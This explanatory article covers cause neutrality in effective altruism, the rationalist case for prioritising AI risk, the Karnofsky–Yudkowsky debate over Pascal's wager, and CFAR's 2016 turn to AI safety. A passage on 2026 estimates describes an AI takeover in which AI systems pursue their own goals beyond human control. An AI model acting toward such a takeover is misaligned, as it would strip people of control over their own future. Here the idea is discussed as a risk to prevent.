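# Cause neutrality in effective altruism and the rationalist focus on AI risk

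## What cause neutrality means and where the two communities come from

Cause neutrality is the principle that people who want to do good should choose which problem to work on by impartially estimating how much good they can do there. It is a core idea of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good and acts on the answer. A "cause" is a broad problem that money or work can address, such as malaria, factory farming, or the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The movement's donors and organisations have usually supported several causes at once. Many people in the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, think spreading support this way is a mistake. They regard AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's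 prospects, and they think it outweighs other causes so heavily that effort spent elsewhere is mostly wasted.

A software engineer with $10,000 to give away this year could buy mosquito nets, fund a campaign against battery cages, support research on AI safety, or split the money among all three. The engineer could instead quit their job and work on one of these problems full-time, but a career is much harder to split than a donation. Large funders who take AI risk very seriously still pay for nets, although someone who has compared the options and thinks AI risk far outweighs the other two seems to have no reason to spend even $1,000 on them. The explanation is partly arithmetic and partly that people mean different things by neutrality.

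### Expected value and the next dollar

Both communities mostly reason with expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome an action might have by its probability and adding up the results. In a hypothetical example, spending a million dollars on mosquito nets almost certainly saves 200 lives, while spending it on a research project has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. The expected value of the research spending is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 lives, five times that of the nets, even though it will probably achieve nothing.

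The project's second million dollars does less good than the first because the project has already hired the best researchers it could find. The second million raises the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points (300 expected lives), and a third raises it by 0.1 points (100 lives). A cause has diminishing returns when each further dollar does less good than the one before. If we assume for simplicity that the nets keep saving 200 lives per million, a donor with one million should give it all to the project. A donor with three million does better to give the project two million and spend the third on nets, which saves 1,500 expected lives instead of the 1,400 from giving the project all three.

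Donations should be compared by marginal impact, the good that the next dollar does, because averages can mislead. Over three million dollars, the project saves an average of about 467 lives per million, far more than the nets would, but its third million does only half as much good as nets would. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe a real case in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. In 2015, Max Dalton, later director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, tried to estimate what an additional dollar would do for research on tropical diseases, as opposed to the average effect of all the dollars already there.

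If the disaster would instead kill ten million people and nothing else changes, the project's first, second and third million dollars would save an expected 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000 lives. Returns diminish as fast as before, but if each further million does about a third as much as the last, the nets become the better buy only at the seventh million. A foundation with billions will reach that point, but most donors, including the engineer with $10,000, never will. So someone who believes in AI risk can fully accept diminishing returns and still give everything to one cause. Whether that is right depends on how likely the disaster is, how much is at stake, how far a dollar shifts the odds, how quickly the good opportunities run out, and how much money the donor has.

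### Schubert's four concepts

In *Understanding cause neutrality* (2017), Schubert distinguished four ideas that effective altruists had been using the word "neutrality" for, and argued that only one of them should be called that.

That one is cause-impartiality, which means selecting causes on the basis of impartial estimates of impact. *Cause neutrality*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the example of a donor who values everyone's welfare equally, has watched a relative decline with dementia, and has good reason to think that dementia research is not the most effective way to help people. An impartial donor in this position would give the money to something else. But a donor who places special weight on people with dementia may be right to fund the research. Schubert therefore distinguishes impartiality about means, which is compatible with any set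 of moral ends, from the further moral commitment to treat everyone's interests impartially. Effective altruists usually have both in mind. Neither requires maximising expected value. A donor who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, or who refuses to violate rights, can still compare causes impartially.

Cause-agnosticism is uncertainty about how the leading causes compare. For example, a donor who cannot tell whether cage-free campaigns or AI safety research does more good is agnostic. Someone who is sure of the top three causes but has no idea about the rest would not ordinarily be called agnostic. Whether the uncertainty is likely to last also matters, because a donor who expects to know more in two years has a reason to keep some options open until then.

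Cause-divergence describes where the money or work goes, whatever the giver believes. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, was the standard example. In 2017 it spent $118 million on global health and development, $43 million on risks from advanced AI and $27 million on farm animal welfare, among other things, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on a single cause, the risk from advanced AI.

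Work is cause-general when any cause can benefit from it. Some of it creates resources that people can move between causes, such as cash, staff with general skills, or recruits willing to switch causes. Better reasoning is different because it improves work on malaria and work on AI at the same time. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, produces both kinds of resource as long as its graduates might work on any cause.

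### How a single-cause view can be neutral

None of the other three follows from impartiality. Someone who has not yet compared the causes should presumably start out agnostic, but the comparison may settle the question. A person can apply the same standard to global health, farm animals, pandemics and AI, and conclude that AI risk outweighs the others a thousandfold. That person is no longer agnostic, has no evident reason to spread resources across causes, and may well prefer hiring an AI safety researcher today to recruiting a flexible generalist who needs three years of retraining. Schubert states explicitly that cause neutrality is compatible with effective altruism concentrating on one cause.

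A rationalist who focuses on a single cause may therefore be cause-neutral in the strict sense, depending on how they chose it. MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, explains cause neutrality as being open in principle to focusing on any problem, with the amount of good done as the only criterion. An AI researcher who would move to biosecurity if the estimates changed meets that standard, but one who chose AI because it was interesting and found the estimates later does not. Donors to other causes can fail it too. Schubert counts measurement techniques that suit particular causes among the sources of partiality, and a donor who trusts only randomised trials has in effect ruled out AI risk before looking at it, since no trial can measure the probability of human extinction.

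Schubert expects the members of a new movement of impartial people to start out spread across causes, because they study different problems and find evidence for different answers. Whether they should stay spread out in the long run depends on how much the causes differ in impact. If the best causes are close, even modest spending can change their order, so it makes sense to fund several. If one has far more impact than the rest, impartial people should converge on it. The value of learning, often cited as a reason to try many causes, can favor either approach. A small grant to the cause ranked second might reveal that it is the best, but people may learn more from studying a poorly understood problem with enormous possible stakes, such as AI risk (Schubert's example), than from studying all the others.

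This makes it hard to judge a movement by its spending. Schubert warns that agreement on one cause and division among several can both have suspicious explanations. Everyone may arrive at the same cause through groupthink, because they admire the same thinkers, work in the same offices and take their friends' agreement as evidence. When a supposedly impartial movement stays divided for years, its members may be keeping their old favourites despite the evidence. Rationalists tend to suspect effective altruists of this kind of favouritism, and are themselves accused of groupthink. Formal methods offer only limited protection, since a person scoring causes for scale, tractability and neglectedness can shade each score towards a favourite. Full impartiality is probably beyond anyone, and Schubert treats it as an ideal to strive towards.

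### Where the two communities came from

Effective altruism began mainly with a focus on poverty. Two former hedge-fund employees, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities did the most good per dollar. In Oxford in 2009, the philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed there in 2011. The two Oxford groups needed a legal umbrella and a name for it. MacAskill's account, *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), records that people had been making do with "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011 the organisers voted on a list that included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and High Impact Alliance, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. They intended the Centre to be a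 purely legal entity with no public presence.

Concern for the far future reached the movement through philosophy. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* singles out Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that delaying technological development causes a vast loss because it delays the settlement of space and the billions of happy lives that could follow. Counting future people enormously increases the value of avoiding extinction, as if the step from 100,000 to ten million lives in the example above were repeated many times.

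The rationalist community, by contrast, grew out of work on AI. Around 2001 Yudkowsky was running a mailing list on advanced AI and was frustrated by what he saw as poor reasoning there. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he left to do AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that such research would need, hoping to find and train other researchers. He and the economist Robin Hanson began the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the basis of LessWrong. From about 2013, many leading members moved to their own blogs or to the offline community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) describes the site's decline in 2015 and 2016 and its relaunch in 2017 by a team under Oliver Habryka.

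Yudkowsky started with AI and turned to rationality as a means of dealing with it, while most early effective altruists started with a general question about doing good and came to AI as one possible answer. This partly explains why supporting a range of causes looks natural to effective altruists but looks to rationalists like a failure to follow the argument. It is little evidence of who is right, and it fits Yudkowsky better than LessWrong's readers, many of whom came for the essays on bias and had no prior interest in AI.

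### Shared people, shared money and loose labels

The groups have overlapped from the start. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" once in 2007, though he declined credit for coining it. In the 2025 essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a long-standing effective altruist recalls LessWrong as one of the best places to discuss effective altruist ideas before the movement had a name. A quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists, but most people who identify with one community do not identify with the other, and in some cities the two communities barely interact. A reader who replied to the essay thought that effective altruists put doing good first and value truth-seeking as a way to do it well, while rationalists roughly reverse these priorities.

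Money has tied the two communities together more closely than shared membership has, at least for a time. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and then $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). A later grant of $7,703,750 was the largest of the three. By June 2022, by the EA Forum's count, LessWrong and its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had received $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, $2 million from the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The ties then loosened. FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that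 it would leave several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Jan Kulveit's *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish* (2024) reports that Good Ventures had stopped funding efforts connected with the rationality community.

Kulveit also explains why the labels are imprecise. "Rationality" with a capital R is a social world centred on Berkeley, with its own jargon and customs. With a small r, it is the habit of reasoning from evidence, which no effective altruist would reject. Many thinkers have ties to both communities without identifying closely with either. The label "effective altruist" is imprecise too. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay posted on the EA Forum, describes a wave of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. MacAskill's list of leaders who endorse the Centre for Effective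 Altruism's definition includes Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, which works on global poverty, and Nate Soares of MIRI, which works only on AI.

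## Is AI risk a Pascal's wager? The exchange between Karnofsky and the rationalists

The argument for putting AI ahead of every other cause rests on four claims: advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe; the catastrophe could kill everyone alive, which would prevent all the lives that might have followed; extra effort can lower the chance; and few people are making that effort, so cheap ways of lowering it are still available. From these claims, a donor can estimate the expected number of lives saved per dollar and compare it with the figure for malaria nets.

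Suppose, for illustration, that a programme costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it would save 80 million expected lives, or one for every $12.50. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the programme would save 400 times as many expected lives per dollar. To match those charities, it would have to save 200,000 expected lives, which means cutting the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000.

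The probability of catastrophe matters mainly because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. A cut of one percentage point would remove a tenth of a 10% risk but all of a 1% risk. The table gives the cost per expected life for the same $1 billion under different assumptions.

| Risk of extinction | Programme removes a tenth of the risk | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $25 | $250 |
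| 10% | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

If only people now alive count, someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a billion dollars would remove a thousandth of it should buy bed nets instead. The answer changes if future people count too, as they do in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Some estimates put the lives at stake at 10^54, and with a number that large, almost any reduction in risk beats almost any other use of money. This is the version of the argument that people compare to Pascal's wager.

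### Yudkowsky's reply

Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that an eternity in heaven is worth so much that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the better bet. Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a secular variant in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic powers to help an astronomical number of people. The story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always promise a number large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value in a naive calculation.

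In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss any gamble with a big payoff as a Pascal's wager. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability of the Christian God is tiny, and because an equally unlikely God might punish people for believing in the Christian one. A large payoff is no reason to assume that a gamble has either problem.

Yudkowsky later used a story about nuclear fission to make the point. The physicist Leo Szilard had seen that a chain reaction might be possible, and Enrico Fermi called it a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky criticized Fermi's estimate itself, rather than his failure to multiply it by the stakes. He argued that Fermi had no physical reason for a number as low as 10%, and might have said 1%,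 or one in ten thousand, if he had known Rabi's reply in advance. In Yudkowsky's view, people who rightly refuse to chase tiny probabilities can always escape an unwelcome conclusion by making up a tiny probability. One easy way is to list everything that must go right for a plan to work and leave out the alternative routes to the same result.

Yudkowsky rejects Pascalian reasoning about existential risk, and has said he would not commit to a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If one plan has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, he expects that some other plan has a better chance.

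An individual donor still has only a minute influence on the outcome under any assumptions. A $100 donation pays for one ten-millionth of the billion-dollar programme above and so lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Yudkowsky does not count this as a Pascal's wager, because any large effort that either succeeds or fails gives each contributor only a tiny chance of changing the result. A single session of engine-failure training almost never prevents a plane crash, and a single vote almost never decides a national election, yet nobody calls the training or the voting a Pascal's mugging. For him, the label would apply only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the enormous payoff to shut down discussion of it.

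This answer to the charge seems right, but it depends on the whole effort having a serious chance of success, and the public case for that was thin. *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong post, asked what the estimate was based on and how MIRI defined success. Its author had read MIRI's standard literature without finding an answer, and had already asked in an open thread, where nobody replied.

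### What Karnofsky objected to

Karnofsky wrote in a GiveWell post (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, a strong opportunity for donors. He later recalled that when he explained his doubts about its strategy to supporters, they would reply "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that was always the end of the discussion (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

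In two posts in 2011, Karnofsky argued that high returns are rare among charities, so when a shaky estimate shows a very high return, the estimate is probably wrong. A donor should start from a prior, a distribution of how effective charities generally are, and adjust it less when the estimate is less reliable. Karnofsky called this a Bayesian adjustment. He used it to justify listening to the intuition that an estimate is too good to be true, and did not want donors to do the calculation explicitly each time.

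*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, illustrates the mechanism with a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". These have a 4,999 in 10,000 chance of being useless (a return of 0), a 5,000 in 10,000 chance of being modestly useful (a return of 1), and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wonderful (a return of 100). The expected return is 0.51, nearly all of it from the modest case. An analyst, who finds the true return half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, then reports a return of 100. This report is four times as likely if the return really is 100 as if it is not, so the probability of a wonderful return rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. The expected return rises only to 0.54.

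The post accepts this arithmetic but disputes the prior. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior is a bell curve and the estimate lies ten standard deviations from the centre, where the curve is roughly 10^22 times lower. A donor with that prior has all but ruled out a highly effective charity before seeing any evidence. The post argues that experience does not support such confidence, and gives asteroid tracking as a counterexample. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent one. By this rough calculation, they saved an expected 10,000 existing lives at $10,000 each. That is twice the $5,000 it costs to save a life with nets, but tracking is as cost-effective as nets if humanity's entire future is worth as much as the people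 alive today.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with the title. In his view, the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a giving opportunity nor shows that it is a good one. He would support an existential risk charity if it made a strong overall case for its likely impact, beyond observing that even a tiny chance of success has a high expected value. He had earlier made a similar point in reply to a fundraising comment for the institute by Louie (2011), explaining that his posts meant that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the institute could produce such evidence.

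He also denied that his prior made saving the world nearly impossible, saying that it described how much better one action could be than another. Suppose one action seems to have a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The first estimate may be too high, but the second may also be far too low, because the person saved will go on to help others, with some small chance of enormous consequences. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons built on 10^30 lives. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the $12.50 figure. For malaria nets to match it, their ripple effects would have to be worth 400 times the lives they save directly, and AI safety work would have to have no ripple effects.

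### The meeting in January 2014

When Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, the three already agreed on more than their supporters probably realised. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records that they all rejected simply multiplying big utilities by small probabilities. They had no satisfactory replacement, because every explicit rule they considered for weighing rival models of the world had problems.

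Karnofsky's main complaint was that "Astronomical Waste" concludes that existential risk is the thing to work on but does not address whether anyone else is already working on it. He thought most of the people he argued with reasoned the same way. Yudkowsky agreed that this "can't possibly be right". He said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. He also did not think GiveWell should put all its money into AI risk at that point. Yudkowsky accepted diminishing returns and disputed only where they set in, although he is often cast as the extreme case of a single-cause rationalist.

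The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much anyone can know about the future. Karnofsky thought that people who tried to visualise where history was going had a terrible track record, while people who simply did good things had an excellent one. He also thought that making the world healthier and richer had made it better at handling surprises. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on events unlike anything in present-day life, such as an AI that improves itself. He asked whether their different views of AI explained the entire disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible.

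Karnofsky also resented a common explanation for GiveWell's choices. In an email exchange that MIRI (2014) published the next month, he imagined a LessWrong reader who ignores GiveWell's recommendations because "I think future people have value". When Karnofsky protests that he thinks so too, the reader asks why he isn't recommending existential risk charities. The reader goes from valuing future people to choosing a charity without considering whether the charity can affect the future.

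### What had changed by 2016

In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces most of the change to the question of why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments.

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. He thought one might be his own distinction between tools and agents. MIRI expected advanced AI to act as an agent that pursues goals, while he thought people might build it as a tool that only answers questions, and friends in technical fields found this intuitive. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk, or afraid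 of looking unserious, and had no specific reason for dismissing it. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. The critics' arguments struck Karnofsky as weak, and none of the researchers he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. After a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded that the unstated counterarguments did not exist and that no field of science had the relevant expertise.

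Progress in AI also changed Karnofsky's mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make it easier to build an agent than a tool. He also found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford expected to give positive reasons for probabilities of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%", rather than argue from infinitesimal chances.

Karnofsky's account of why he changed his mind removes one reason to doubt AI risk, since he had been wrong to treat experts' silence as evidence against it. It is weaker evidence that MIRI or anyone else could lower the risk, and Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made its first grant to the institute that year. Karnofsky also mentions that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to effective altruists. He thought his changing social circle played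 a relatively minor part in his change of mind, but that is hard for him or anyone else to check.

Karnofsky kept much of his old position. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and he still thought effective altruists paid too little attention to whether a project gets feedback on how it is doing. He also still held that giving to GiveWell's top charities can be rational for someone who cares about future generations, and that someone with little time to investigate could reasonably prefer them. His later case for spreading a large funder's money across causes builds on similar doubts about any single line of reasoning.

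### Estimates in 2026

People in AI safety now give probabilities far too high to call infinitesimal. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He reportedly put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His reported estimate for the next three years was near 50% if AI labs fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

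A takeover is not the same as extinction, so these figures need adjusting before they can be used in the table. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If a takeover killed half of humanity on average (an invented figure), every cost in the table would double, but AI work would still be far more cost-effective than nets in most cells.

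The blogger Ozy Brennan is more sceptical. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, for two main reasons. People who conclude that AI will kill everyone take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who think it will only automate programming do other work, so the field attracts the most worried people. AI has also done best in software, which its builders understand best, and the physical world may be much harder. Even so, Brennan thinks a 1% chance of killing everyone calls for heavy regulation. People reason about probabilities of that size all the time, such as the chance that an American is in prison or jail, which is also roughly 1%.

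Earlier critics doubted that the probabilities meant anything. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in an essay that LessWrong readers discussed under the title *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, argued that such low estimates come from poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews doubted that anyone understood the risks precisely enough to tell whether a charity cut the odds of doom by a minuscule amount or by one many orders of magnitude smaller. Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that the AI risk movement neither depended on arguments from tiny probabilities nor used them very often. This is a fair answer about the size of the risk, but Matthews was asking how much a charity could reduce it, which cannot be determined from an estimate that catastrophe is 10% or 50% likely.

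### Does the effort lower the risk?

A sceptic can dispute every number in the $12.50 example. The probability of catastrophe may be below 1%, or a catastrophe may leave most people alive. The cause may also no longer be neglected. Karnofsky already worried about this in 2015, when the attention that had convinced him seemed to be convincing other donors too. Each objection reduces the estimated benefit, but the 400-fold lead over nets could shrink a lot before it disappeared. The weakest input is the assumption that a billion dollars reduces the risk by any particular amount.

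Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, made an early attempt to estimate this in a 2009 talk. Salamon gave an 80% chance that people would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40% chance that safeguards would arrive in time, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. Multiplied together, these give a little under 8%, and Salamon's estimate worked out at about eight lives saved per dollar. Yudkowsky remarked that people start internet companies on odds like 7%. A critic on LessWrong objected to the 30%, arguing that to justify a donation to one organisation, it has to be the probability that humanity survives if that organisation gets the money and dies if it doesn't, which is surely much lower. By 2014 Salamon no longer considered the estimate robust, according to Muehlhauser.

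One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, similarly argued, in more general terms, that the risk may be large while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small. Yudkowsky's answer about slices of probability works if the slices add up to a meaningful total. They do for voting, because we know how votes decide elections, but nobody has a comparable model of how research papers or grants change what an AI lab builds.

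The effort could also make things worse, because research meant to make AI safer may make it more useful and so speed up its development. Suppose the billion-dollar programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut falls to 0.2 points and the cost per life rises to $62.50, still far better than nets. The programme stays ahead of nets only if the chance that it helps is above 50.125%, so at 50.1% it falls behind. Nobody can estimate the effect of AI safety work to a tenth of a percentage point. When a ranking depends on a difference that small, Karnofsky's demand for a specific case, with evidence for each step, seems hard to refuse.

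Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser raised a version of this worry about global health in 2014. They suggested that faster economic growth might speed up AI research more than safety research, because AI research is easier to split among many teams. Ordinary good works could therefore be harmful in the long run. They were much less sure of this than of their other views about AI. But the possibility means that donors who buy bed nets still face uncertainty about the long-term future, though the lives saved now are far more certain.

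Christiano's estimates leave the question open too. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he argued that no single current approach gives better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would find a solution while their abilities were growing fast. He also wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A donor who accepts his probabilities still has to estimate how much difference alignment research, better security or a campaign for a pause would make, and decide which to pay for.

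## The Center for Applied Rationality gives up cause neutrality, 2016

If nobody knows which work lowers the risk from AI, one option is to fund efforts to help the people who have to find out think more clearly. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. CFAR was based in Berkeley and taught people to form more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively, in workshops open to the general public. In December 2016 Salamon, who had replaced Galef as president that year, announced that CFAR would now focus on AI safety.

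The change was bigger for Galef and Smith than for Salamon, because they had joined to build a cause-neutral organisation. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up" with both of them, and blamed poor planning rather than deviousness. A commenter who knew her thinking gave a longer history in *Ozy’s thoughts on CFAR’s mission statement*, a LessWrong discussion. According to the commenter, Salamon had decided years earlier that AI risk was the most important problem, and CFAR began as a spin-off from MIRI, where projects to improve rationality were taking up too much attention. The commenter said she sincerely wanted to make everyone more rational, but created CFAR because she thought that solving the AI problem required it. If that is right, the announcement partly acknowledged a purpose that CFAR had had from the start.

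### Salamon's reasons

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that poor reasoning, by individuals and by groups, held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. She considered AI safety a research problem, and thought nobody yet had views that others could adopt to solve it. CFAR would therefore teach thinking skills rather than spread its own views about AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predictions. Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that a higher Brier score means less accurate predictions.

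She wanted to concentrate on machine learning students and researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who seriously wanted to understand how thinking works. She suspected that training them would improve humanity's chance of survival more per dollar than training anyone else. She added that this was partly because of who worked at CFAR, and that a centre with different staff might do more good by training civil servants. She asked readers who would miss out whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker with bad rationality skills.

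The general workshops would continue, with less direct attention but about as much development time. Salamon thought that a varied community improved the techniques and kept them sound, and CFAR also needed the fees. She had added a note saying that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety" but that some of its workshops would not start from AI, and she deleted it after a reader objected to the framing. When Zolayvar (2016) put the change up for discussion in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon suggested the formula "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly. She seems to have meant that people who study only what is obviously useful for AI will miss techniques they would have found by following their curiosity.

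### What CFAR would keep

In the follow-up, Salamon promised that CFAR would tell students everything they would want to know, even information that the staff thought likely to mislead them. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let them develop their own values and arguments. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it. A reader illustrated the first promise with the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about a policy. The social democrat should share all the relevant evidence, including the evidence for low taxes, rather than just argue for high ones.

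CFAR gave up some parts of cause neutrality. It was too small to emphasize every use of rationality equally or aim its workshops equally at everyone, and it would not pretend to have no viewpoint. A reader who still had doubts about the change agreed that hiding CFAR's views would be wrong, but wanted it to avoid taking unnecessary positions.

Another reader was surprised that general principles of truth-finding had to be tailored to a use. The commenter who described CFAR's origins speculated that most people rarely need to sift mediocre evidence or reason carefully with probabilities, so CFAR had struggled to develop that part of its curriculum. People working on AI safety need both skills all the time, the commenter suggested, and their work could give CFAR's staff real problems to practise on.

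In Schubert's terms, Salamon could still claim cause-impartiality, since she had chosen AI by estimating its importance. She gave up a commitment to cause-general work and also some cause-divergence, because fewer graduates would work on other problems. Her promises to students do not correspond to any of the four concepts. A teacher can be entirely fair to students who disagree about AI and still have picked them for their potential usefulness to AI safety.

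### The objections

Several people told Salamon that they, too, thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that CFAR should stay neutral for that reason. They argued that an open focus on AI would put off people who might otherwise come and be persuaded. One person who had enjoyed the May workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. This person doubted much of MIRI's work but was open to changing their mind, and worried about how their friends would react to any association with AI safety.

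The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first "minicamps" in 2011, worked on homelessness, and expected to stop making a modest annual donation. The lawyer agreed that AI risk was a very important cause, but worried about how the change would affect the methods of rationality, which were still young. If CFAR officially held that AI mattered most, and its staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only the methods that supported that view. The lawyer argued that even perfect honesty would not fully solve this, because people who prioritise AI may think alike in other ways, and CFAR would miss what it could learn from people who think differently.

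Ozy Brennan made a similar argument with an imaginary CFAR devoted to deworming, the mass treatment of children for parasitic worms. Suppose knowing how to read a study is an important rationality skill, and people who learn it become less enthusiastic about deworming. The staff might avoid teaching it, or they might run a pilot class, see enthusiasm drop, and conclude that reading studies makes people irrational. One reply in the discussion was that a CFAR unable to pass such an elementary test would fail even without a favoured cause. That reply seems too hasty, because the staff in Brennan's example sincerely believe they have tested the class and found it harmful.

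The lawyer also objected that progress on AI risk is hard to measure, so nobody can tell whether a new thinking technique helps. AI safety has no figure like the global temperature or the number of nuclear warheads secured to show whether the work is going badly. If CFAR trained all the leading experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, few people would be left who could tell it that it was failing. Someone else made the jibe that if CFAR could reliably cure the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, it could make a fortune selling the cure to software companies. The jibe does show an advantage of teaching a general audience, since software teams find out within months whether they met their deadlines.

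The lawyer did not object to some seminars for AI researchers, only to CFAR going from half of its work to all of it. In the lawyer's example, CFAR would replace two seminars a quarter for AI researchers and two for the public with four for AI researchers, and the ideas lost by dropping the public seminars would harm AI safety more than the extra AI seminars helped it. For the mixed programme to do more for AI safety, the public seminars would have to make each AI seminar twice as useful. If the third and fourth AI seminars did only half as much good as the first two, because the best candidates had already attended, the public seminars would have to make each AI seminar 50% more useful. Either improvement seems a lot to expect from a more varied set of students.

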